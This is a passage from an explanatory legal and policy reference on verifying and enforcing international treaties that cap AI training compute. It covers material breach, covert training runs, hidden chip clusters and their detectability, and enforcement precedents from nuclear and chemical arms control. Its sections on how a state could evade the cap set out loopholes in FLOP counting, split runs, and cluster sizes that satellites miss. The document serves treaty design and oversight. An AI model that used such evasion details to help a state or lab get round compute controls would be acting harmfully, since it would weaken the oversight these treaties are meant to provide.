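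### Obstructing verification

B can commit a material breach without training anything, by shutting out the inspectors. The other parties accept limits on their own AI industries on the understanding that they can check B's. Without inspections, they lose that assurance whether or not B has exceeded the cap.

North Korea's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for acting on intelligence, shows that a state can be found in non-compliance without proof that it diverted nuclear material to weapons. In February 1993 the agency demanded special inspections of two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its inspection agreement and reported it to the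 Security Council, because the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons.

The MIRI draft goes further. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what a cluster is doing, the chips must be powered off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. B would therefore violate the agreement by running an unverifiable cluster, even if the chips were only answering customers' questions.

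Some refusals of access are lawful, though. If B sat on the Executive Council, it could veto a challenge inspection. A country need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit, and the inspectors need its approval. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres. A has to show that B refused access it was required to give.

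On the significance reading, how long B refuses and what it withholds also matter. For ten days in 1990, the Soviet Union stopped Americans from x-raying missiles, and the INF Treaty survived. A similar delay at one data centre would not justify ending a compute cap, unless there were signs that B was using the time to move chips or delete records. Under the draft, B must open a suspected site within 24 hours, so a refusal lasting months would be a serious violation.

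Miotti's treaty has no equivalent duty. Its parties only promise to negotiate a protocol for outside investigators, so B could refuse every inspection without breaching the treaty, as long as it was negotiating in good faith.

### A private company's run

Private companies do most large-scale training, so a company is the most likely violator. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but state ownership alone is not enough.

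A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the Iranian government was not shown to have ordered it. The World Court held in 1980 that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. If B's army found and used a model that a company had trained illegally, A could similarly argue that B had adopted the violation.

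Otherwise, A has to rely on B's own duties. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, B must not "permit" an oversized run by anyone in its jurisdiction. If B passed a strict law, inspected its data centres and was deceived, it has arguably not permitted the run. Article I is broader, since under it each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence. This could mean that B is responsible whenever prevention fails.

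International courts usually read a duty to prevent something as a duty to make a proper effort. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the World Court required states to use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, but not to succeed. On that approach, if a company trained a model at ten times the cap even though B had done everything it reasonably could to prevent it, A would have no ground under Article IV for ending the treaty.

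A may have a better claim based on the chips. Article V says that each party "ensures" that all covered chip clusters are in declared facilities, which sounds much more like a guarantee. A company needs a large cluster to finish an oversized run in a reasonable time. If the cluster was undeclared, B has probably violated Article V, however hard it tried. If it was declared, B and the inspectors have to explain how they missed the run.

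Miotti's wording is less strict on governments. A state "undertakes to prohibit" oversized systems and to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, so a good law and an honest attempt to enforce it would usually be enough to comply.

### A run that the state stops itself

Suppose B's officials discover that a company's run has reached 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they stop and report it. Article IV requires B to do this and allows the run to resume only with the technical body's approval.

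A strict lawyer could call the run a material breach by B if the duty to prevent such runs is a guarantee. But the drafters expected states to discover such runs, and would hardly have required B to report one if the report entitled A to end the agreement. The better view is that B has not permitted the run, or at least that the violation is not significant. If governments responded to honest reports with termination, B's officials would learn not to report the next run.

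If B stops the run but conceals it, B has violated the duty to report, and A would have reason to ask what else B has concealed. Halting a run at 1.5 × 10²⁴ also leaves a partly trained model that used 50% more compute than the cap allows, and Article IV doesn't require B to delete it. If B let the company use the model, A could fairly doubt that the violation had ended.

### Disputes over counting

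The two drafts count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, his treaty would count none of the arithmetic in a run that used only 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A sensible tribunal would probably convert the lower-precision operations, for example by counting four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation.

The MIRI draft's rule of taking the higher count avoids this loophole, but the draft gives no formula for the 16-bit equivalent. Its definition of chip capacity scales with the number of bits, which suggests counting a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones. An H100 performs 32-bit operations about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit ones, so a government might instead count each as 15.

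| Run | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁴: over the cap | Zero if read literally, 4 × 10²³ if converted by bits: under the cap |
| 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁴ if converted by bits, about 9 × 10²⁴ by chip speed: over the cap | 6 × 10²³: under the cap |

The conversion method alone could turn a 20% overrun into one of almost 800%, which could decide whether the violation is significant. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its parameters, and the draft also does not specify whether the computation for those attempts counts towards the run. Nor does it address work that a developer loses in a crash and repeats.

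B would not be repudiating the treaty by arguing for a method that favours B, but if a tribunal rejected that method, B would still have exceeded the cap. The parties could prevent most of these disputes with a technical annex containing a conversion table and a few worked examples.

### Small runs and changing limits

The MIRI draft limits each run and has no rule for adding runs together. B could take a model that existed before the agreement and post-train it ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time. Each run would be just under the limit, but the total would be nine times the limit.

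The law of state responsibility helps only a little, because under the Commission's articles a series of acts can amount to one breach only if the obligation defines them as wrongful in aggregate, and the cap does not. A would do better to argue that all ten runs were one, because the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and these runs kept optimising the same ones. That argument would not apply to a hundred unrelated models trained with 10²² FLOP each, which use 10²⁴ FLOP in total but do not produce one powerful model.

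B would also have needed approval for all ten runs, since each was above 10²² FLOP. If inspectors approved them all with full knowledge of the plan, A could hardly call the total a material breach later. If B reported none of them, the secrecy would support an argument that B was evading the cap in bad faith. The chip rules already forbid states from splitting clusters to avoid declaring them, and the drafters could easily add a similar rule for runs.

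The limits may also change. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects any agreed standard to need revising within a year or two. Miotti's treaty provides for annual reviews and a future agency that could adjust the limits. *Taking control* (2023), the policy paper behind it, proposes an international body to set and update the 10²⁴ figure.

Suppose the head of the MIRI draft's technical body uses the thirty-day emergency power to halve the cap to 5 × 10²³ on 1 March. B lets a run that it lawfully began in February reach 7 × 10²³ on 10 March. The Council does not approve the change, and the old cap returns at the end of the month.

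A state is responsible for breaking an obligation that bound it at the time, so B committed a breach on 10 March, and restoring the old cap later does not undo it. The lower cap bound B, even though B had never agreed to that number, because B had agreed to the procedure for setting it. On the strict reading the breach is material. On the significance reading, the answer depends on why the head lowered the cap. If the head was only being cautious, B's overrun is minor. If researchers had just found an algorithm with the transformer's 7.2-fold saving, a run of 7 × 10²³ would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁴ at the old efficiency, and B's decision to continue would be serious.

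Finke points out that raising the compute cap far enough would amount to ending the treaty, so the parties should be as careful about who can raise it as about who can withdraw.

### Six cases

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own. They apply Article 60 to Scher and colleagues' version of the MIRI draft, and they assume that A can prove the facts and that B's government is responsible for them. No court or government has ruled on such a case. Under Miotti's treaty, only the covert run would clearly be a breach. The 1% overrun would depend on how the parties counted operations, and the other four cases would fall under vague duties or none.

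| Case | Any violation of an essential provision is material | Only a significant violation is material |
|---|---|---|
| **Late report:** B reports a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP three days after it starts | Doubtful, because the reporting duty may not be essential | No |
| **1% overrun:** B trains a model with 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, unless B does it repeatedly and on purpose |
| **Undeclared cluster:** B leaves 20 H100s off its register | Yes | No, unless it is one of many; alone it would need over a year and a half to reach the cap |
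| **Refused inspection:** B keeps out inspectors to whom it owes access | Yes | Yes, if B persists; probably not for a short delay that it explains |
| **Diverted chips:** B secretly moves 1,000 H100s from a declared site to an undeclared one | Yes | Yes, because they could pass the cap in about twelve days at full speed |
| **Covert run:** B secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap | Yes | Yes |

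## When a covert training run would be large enough to matter

Article 60 would let A end the treaty over B's secret training run, but A also has to judge how quickly it must act. To apply the American test of military significance to computation, A needs to know what B would gain from the run and how long it would take.

### What B would gain

The gain from a secret run depends on why the states agreed to a cap. If they wanted parity, the run matters when it gives B a lead that A cannot quickly close. If B secretly trained a model with ten times the compute allowed by the MIRI draft, A could match the run in under two weeks using 10,000 H100-equivalents from its declared chips. A would be in a similar position to the United States under New START, which could quickly load extra warheads onto its own missiles. A small lead would be more dangerous if B's new model could speed up AI research,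 because B could move further ahead during those weeks.

The MIRI draft has a different purpose. Its preamble names the danger as the deaths of all people, including B's own citizens. In that case A gains nothing by matching B, since a second oversized run would only add another chance of disaster. Nitze's aim of denying the violator its benefit doesn't apply either, because the violator gets none. A has to stop the run before it finishes, or at least stop anyone from using the model. The violator's identity also matters less. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so a small country with 2,000 chips could worry A as much as a superpower.

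Under either purpose, a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would not matter much today. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, are both free to download, so a secret model of that size made with similar methods would give B little it could not already get. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave room for better algorithms and because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. At first, a significant run would therefore probably exceed the cap by some unknown factor, so the times are worth calculating for a cap of 10²⁶ as well as 10²⁴.

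### How long a run would take

Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic and gets half of the chips' top speed. They calculate that 16 H100s would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which implies the speed of each chip:

**10²² ÷ (16 chips × 7.3 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP per second**

That is about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so:

**days needed = cap ÷ (number of chips × 8.5 × 10¹⁹)**

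For a cap of 10²⁴, this comes to about 11,700 days divided by the number of chips. Reaching a cap of 10²⁶ takes a hundred times as long. The last column of the table gives Scher and colleagues' rough estimates of how easily authorities and intelligence services could find a cluster of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Quite difficult |
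| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Becoming difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. The calculation assumes doubling the number of chips halves the time, but large clusters do not quite achieve this. It also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that usually come before a successful run. B would probably need longer than the times in the table, perhaps several times longer if it had little experience.

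The calculation also shows that the draft's declaration threshold is poorly matched to its cap on further training of existing models. A cluster of 16 H100s is just small enough to be exempt from declaration, and it would take a reassuringly long two years to reach the training cap. But the cap on further training is only 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in 73 days. Scher and colleagues mention that the declaration threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but that would lengthen the time only to about five months.

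### Why undeclared chips have to count

Suppose A suspects that B is training an oversized model. The draft gives B five days to clarify the matter. If the Executive Council then calls a challenge inspection, B has 24 hours to open the site. Even if the Council agrees at once, six days can pass before an inspector enters.

In six days, about 2,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 could do five times as much. A can shorten the delay to 24 hours by requesting a challenge inspection immediately, but 10,000 chips could still reach about 85% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap in that time. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the procedure is fast enough for all but the largest sites, since 10,000 chips would reach only about 5% of the cap in six days.

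These figures make A's position look better than it is, because they count from A's complaint rather than from the start of B's training. From outside, a cluster training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions with an old model, so A might never notice that training had started. If A waits for proof of an oversized run, it will usually get that proof after the run has ended.

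The hidden cluster gives much earlier warning than the training run, because a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that usually take months to complete, while the run may take days. For large clusters, A therefore has to treat the undeclared chips as the significant violation, whether or not it can show what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors similarly act on missing plutonium without waiting for a bomb. A has some legal support for this, because the duty to declare chips is essential to the treaty.

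How large a hidden cluster must be to matter depends on how long A needs to find and stop it. If that takes 60 days after B finishes building the cluster, any cluster larger than about 195 H100-equivalents could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP before A stops it. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 19,500 H100-equivalents.

Satellites can probably find a cluster of 19,500 chips but not one of 195. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten report a test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about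 100 H100s. With 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, inspectors could not visit them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to conceal it. They expect around a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to remain untraced to an owner even after further work. One per cent of those untraced chips, gathered in one place, could exceed the MIRI cap in little more than a day.

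A therefore cannot verify the MIRI cap effectively with satellites alone. Other sources, such as sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, may help with smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers and intelligence work as unclear, and their study covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run that barely broke the MIRI cap would fall well below the scale their study covers.

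Scher and colleagues account for these times in their plan to bring existing chips under control. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, if it started when the agreement took effect. The plan is sensible, but it fits poorly with the draft's single deadline of 120 days for registering all covered clusters.

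### Buying more time

If A cannot detect a violation sooner, the treaty can give it more time by limiting how fast a training run can proceed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The two proposals with the highest cap also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰. A run held to 10¹⁹ would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one held to 10²⁰ would take about four months. B could break the speed limit too, but it would need far more hardware, and a larger site is easier to find.

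The MIRI draft has no speed limit of that kind, but its technical body may restrict the connections between chips at declared sites. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the restriction would slow a large training run while still letting a company serve its customers. The restriction matters most if B openly expels the inspectors, because a declared site with 100,000 H100s and no such restriction could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, too soon for most governments to meet.

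The draft also lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, so that no party builds up the capacity to exceed the compute cap quickly. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of current AI, and because they are optimistic that monitoring can work. Their optimism seems reasonable for the largest clusters, but for clusters of a few hundred chips it depends heavily on tracing sales and on whether people who know about a secret project will report it.

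### Why a fixed cap ages

All these times would shorten as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, taken from research published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year.

Suppose governments decide on signing day that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be dangerous. The table shows what B would need to build an equally capable model in 90 days.

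| Years after signing | FLOP, sixfold gains | Chips, sixfold gains | FLOP, threefold gains | Chips, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |

At the sixfold rate, B's cluster shrinks in one year from a size that satellites can probably find to one they probably cannot. After three years the run no longer exceeds even the MIRI cap, and B could apply for permission to carry it out.

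To keep the cap equally strict, the treaty body would have to lower both the cap and the chip threshold by about 14% every month. A threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall to fewer than three after a year and less than half of one after two, and inspectors would then be looking for ordinary computers. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore have permitted some of the most capable models in the world.

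He added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had usually been too high. If A's analysts inferred the size of B's run from the abilities of the finished model, they would probably overestimate it, much as American officials overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests. A might then accuse B of breaking a cap that B had kept.

However, neither yearly rate necessarily applies under a treaty, because both describe a period when companies competed freely and could run as many experiments as they could afford. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap that also limited experiments would probably slow the gains. Any estimate of how much would be a guess, and B might continue the research in secret. A treaty body would do better to measure progress than to assume a rate. The MIRI draft would let it do this by testing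 any model that a party trains under the limits and using the results to revise those limits.

### Perplexity as an alternative

A limit on a model's measured ability would not age in the same way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that laboratories limit pretraining loss, which can also be stated as perplexity. Before each new fragment of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a floor that developers agreed not to go below.

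OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment of text a probability of about 37%, and the 0.76 model about 47%. These small differences in loss accompany very large differences in ability.

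A limit on loss is attractive for a treaty because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. If B finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the computation, the model still reaches the same loss, so the limit still applies.

Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that a limit on loss would miss what later training adds. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his comparison of GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o1 scores 142.5, a difference that arose after pretraining. He also thinks loss is easy to game, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

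The companies' scores are also not currently comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. A common test would solve this, but only if everyone kept the test material out of training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. His data also come from a time without limits, and companies that could no longer improve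 pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

A needs B's model to measure its perplexity, and A will not have the model if it has not found the cluster where B covertly trained it. But A can look for chips without B's cooperation, because they occupy space and use electricity. Perplexity therefore cannot replace a FLOP cap in a treaty between rivals, but it could help keep the cap up to date. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP under inspection predicted a common test text better each year, the treaty body would know that its cap was getting looser and roughly how fast.

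### Gains without new training

A model can also become more useful after training has stopped. Its owner can let it work longer on each problem, write better instructions for it, or run many copies at once. Running a finished model is called inference. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that improved by reasoning at length before it answered. It also had extra reinforcement learning, so its lead over GPT-4o does not show how much the longer reasoning contributed. Perplexity does not measure this gain either. overfeed.news lists Pachocki's observation that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

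The MIRI draft's cap does not cover inference, because inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged. B could let an approved model think a thousand times longer without using any of its training allowance. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out prompting, but the commentary on its research ban would include better algorithms for inference, so the boundary between permitted and prohibited work is unclear. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at a critical task.

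They judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They also warned that if anyone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive checks. Their judgment now looks dated, because Pachocki credits existing models with groundbreaking mathematics. A cap signed today would leave those models with their owners.

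A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four months to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could run copies of an existing model on the day B switched it on. If those copies were good enough to do AI research, A would have to treat the undeclared cluster as a significant violation even if it could prove that B was not training anything there.

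## Thresholds and consequences written into agreements

A and B can decide in the treaty how serious a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be, instead of arguing about it after someone finds one, when agreement would be hardest. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention preserves a treaty's own rules on breach, so the drafters may choose what counts as a serious violation, who decides that one has occurred, and what follows.

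Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-related Treaties*, writes that states can design different enforcement mechanisms for each treaty, as long as they respect general international law, including the ban on the use of force. Many governments have put more work into detecting violations than into responding to them. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, called the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and gave North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

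### Chemical weapons: serious damage to the treaty

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for several levels of response. The Executive Council may ask a state with a compliance problem to correct it by a set date. If the state misses the date, the Conference of all the parties may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty until it complies. If prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures that conform to international law. The Conference refers especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

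This trigger is broader than material breach in one way and narrower in another. It applies when damage may happen, even if none has yet, but violating an essential provision is not enough by itself. The United States and Russia were probably in material breach when they missed the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons stockpiles, but it would be hard to argue that this threatened serious damage to the ban, since both were destroying the weapons under inspection.

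Syria has been the main test. Investigators concluded in 2020 that its air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved, and Syria did not. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. In November 2023 it recommended that parties stop transfers to Syria of certain chemicals and equipment. Syria could not block these decisions, because the Conference can act by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. But Syria lost its vote four years after the attacks, which would be too slow for a compute cap.

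### Nuclear inspections: significant quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a numerical threshold called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

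The agency pairs these amounts with timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion:

- one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium
- three months for the same material inside spent fuel
- one year for low-enriched uranium

The goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. They apply the same reasoning as the American test of military significance, but both numbers in the comparison are published.

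Neither number is a legal threshold. Diverting 2 kg of plutonium breaches a state's safeguards agreement, just as diverting 8 kg does. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state is in non-compliance, normally by majority. It can report the state to the Security Council, cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material. In 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance without proof that a significant quantity was missing.

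The numbers still help engineers decide how good their cameras and seals must be, and they help governments compare cases. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, a unit defined before the crisis.

A treaty body could similarly publish a significant quantity of chips, based on how many it would take to reach the cap before inspectors could intervene. Unlike the plutonium figure, this number would need frequent revision as algorithms improved.

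### The Iran deal: significant non-performance

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and included a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. Any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

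Crowell's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* explains that any permanent member could therefore ensure the return of sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Snapback thus reversed the effect of the veto, which normally protects the accused state and its friends. According to Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025), the notifying state could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue was resolved, and restored sanctions would not apply retroactively.

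Neither the deal nor the resolution defined "significant". The participating state only had to believe that the threshold had been crossed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) gave notice on 28 August 2025, with the mechanism due to expire that October. The E3 (2025) wrote that they held their belief "based on clear factual evidence". By then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years, so almost any definition of "significant" would have covered the case.

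South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. The Independent's *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (2025) reported that it won four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, the Council voted 9 to 4 against a six-month extension, according to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

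The dispute then moved to whether the E3 had been entitled to use the mechanism. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records Britain's representative arguing that the resolution required only a participant's notification. Opponents pointed to 2020, when the United States had tried to invoke snapback two years after leaving the deal and the UN Secretariat had taken no steps to restore the sanctions. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, they accused the Secretariat of taking sides by acting this time. China and Russia did not accept that the sanctions were back in force, which shows that an automatic clause can get past a veto without making powerful states carry out the result.

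The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the return of UN sanctions also restored old prohibitions on uranium enrichment and missile development. Iran responded by moving to suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA inspectors, who were the best source of evidence on whether it was obeying those prohibitions.

### Supreme interests: leaving without a breach

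Under the "supreme interests" clauses typical of arms control agreements, including the ABM and INF treaties, a state decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving. It has to give notice and usually a statement of reasons, but it does not have to show that anyone broke the treaty. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, not a Russian violation.

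Notice periods for withdrawal vary, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments, including the United States, never accepted this, so they still regard North Korea as bound by the treaty and in breach of it.

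Iran may provide the next case. In September 2026, its lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), an Iranian state media report. They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). Iran could easily cite the American and Israeli attacks of 2026 as an extraordinary event. If it left lawfully, its safeguards agreement would also lapse, because that agreement lasts only while Iran is a party to the treaty. Iran would remain responsible for any earlier violations.

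| Agreement | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Failure to correct a problem by a set date; or possible "serious damage to the object and purpose" | Conference of the parties, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Loss of treaty rights; recommended collective measures; referral to the UN |
| IAEA safeguards | Non-compliance of any size; significant quantities guide the inspectors | Board of Governors, normally by majority | Report to the Security Council; loss of assistance |
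| 2015 Iran deal | A participant's belief that there is "significant non-performance" | The accuser, unless the Security Council votes otherwise within 30 days | UN sanctions return |
| Supreme-interests clauses | "Extraordinary events"; no breach needed | The departing state | Its obligations end after the notice period |

### Article XI of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft's dispute procedure is based partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention's but has shorter deadlines. Any party may raise a concern about another's compliance, and must share it with the treaty body's head and the Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

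If the answer does not resolve the matter, the accuser may ask the Council to help, which can include a request for a challenge inspection. The Council may have the technical staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it determines that there was a violation, it may do any of four things:

- require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities
- require the violator to give up AI hardware
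- call for sanctions
- recommend Protective Actions, which can include military strikes

The drafters did not adopt the chemical treaty's threshold of serious damage, so any violation makes all four consequences available. Nothing in Article XI ties the response to the severity of the violation. A state that mistreated a whistleblower would face the same possible consequences as one that ran a secret training programme, although Article XII would still require evidence of work aimed at superintelligence before anyone could use force. The Council has no deadline for its decision, so months of deliberation could follow the quick initial exchange.

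### When the accused has a vote

If A and B are the United States and China, the only initial Council members in Scher and colleagues' version, B can veto a finding of violation as well as inspections, and can therefore block all four consequences. Article XI can work against a third country that both powers agree to confront, but between the two of them it provides only for questions and a meeting, roughly what the Cold War consultative commissions provided.

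A would still have some leverage without B's agreement. A's inspectors could refuse to approve B's larger lawful training runs until B explained itself. Each Council member may also veto the technical body's decisions, and that body must approve every transfer of AI chips, so A could freeze B's chip transfers and B could do the same in return. Since the draft does not exclude Article 60 or the law of countermeasures, A probably keeps those remedies as well.

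*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses majority voting, so B would have no veto. A challenge inspection needs eight of the Council's 15 votes. The text requires simply "a majority" for a finding of violation. If that means a majority of the members present, six votes could be enough, because the quorum is ten. That is weak support for telling China or the United States to surrender its chips, and either might refuse to join a treaty that allowed it.

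The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Excluding both would leave nobody to vote in a two-member council, but the drafters could reverse the default so that an inspection proceeds unless both members agree to cancel it. The accused member could then no longer block it alone. The existing limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would restrain a member that used them to harass the other.

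### Leaving a compute cap

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with the usual supreme-interests clause, then adds conditions that Scher and colleagues do not readily find in earlier treaties. During its 12 months' notice, a withdrawing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. In practice, a state that withdrew would have to give up frontier AI.

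The clause is meant to stop a state from leaving with its chips and starting a forbidden run the next day. But it treats a complying state just as harshly. If state A wanted to leave because state B had cheated, A would have to hand over its chips, and B, as a Council member, could refuse to approve any place for them to go, forcing A to disable them. A would do much better to suspend the treaty under Article 60, which does not require a state to give up its chips. The drafters should say whether a state that leaves in response to another's proven violation must still disarm.

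Enforcement is the other weakness, because a state that intends to race for superintelligence is unlikely to export its data centres first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences.

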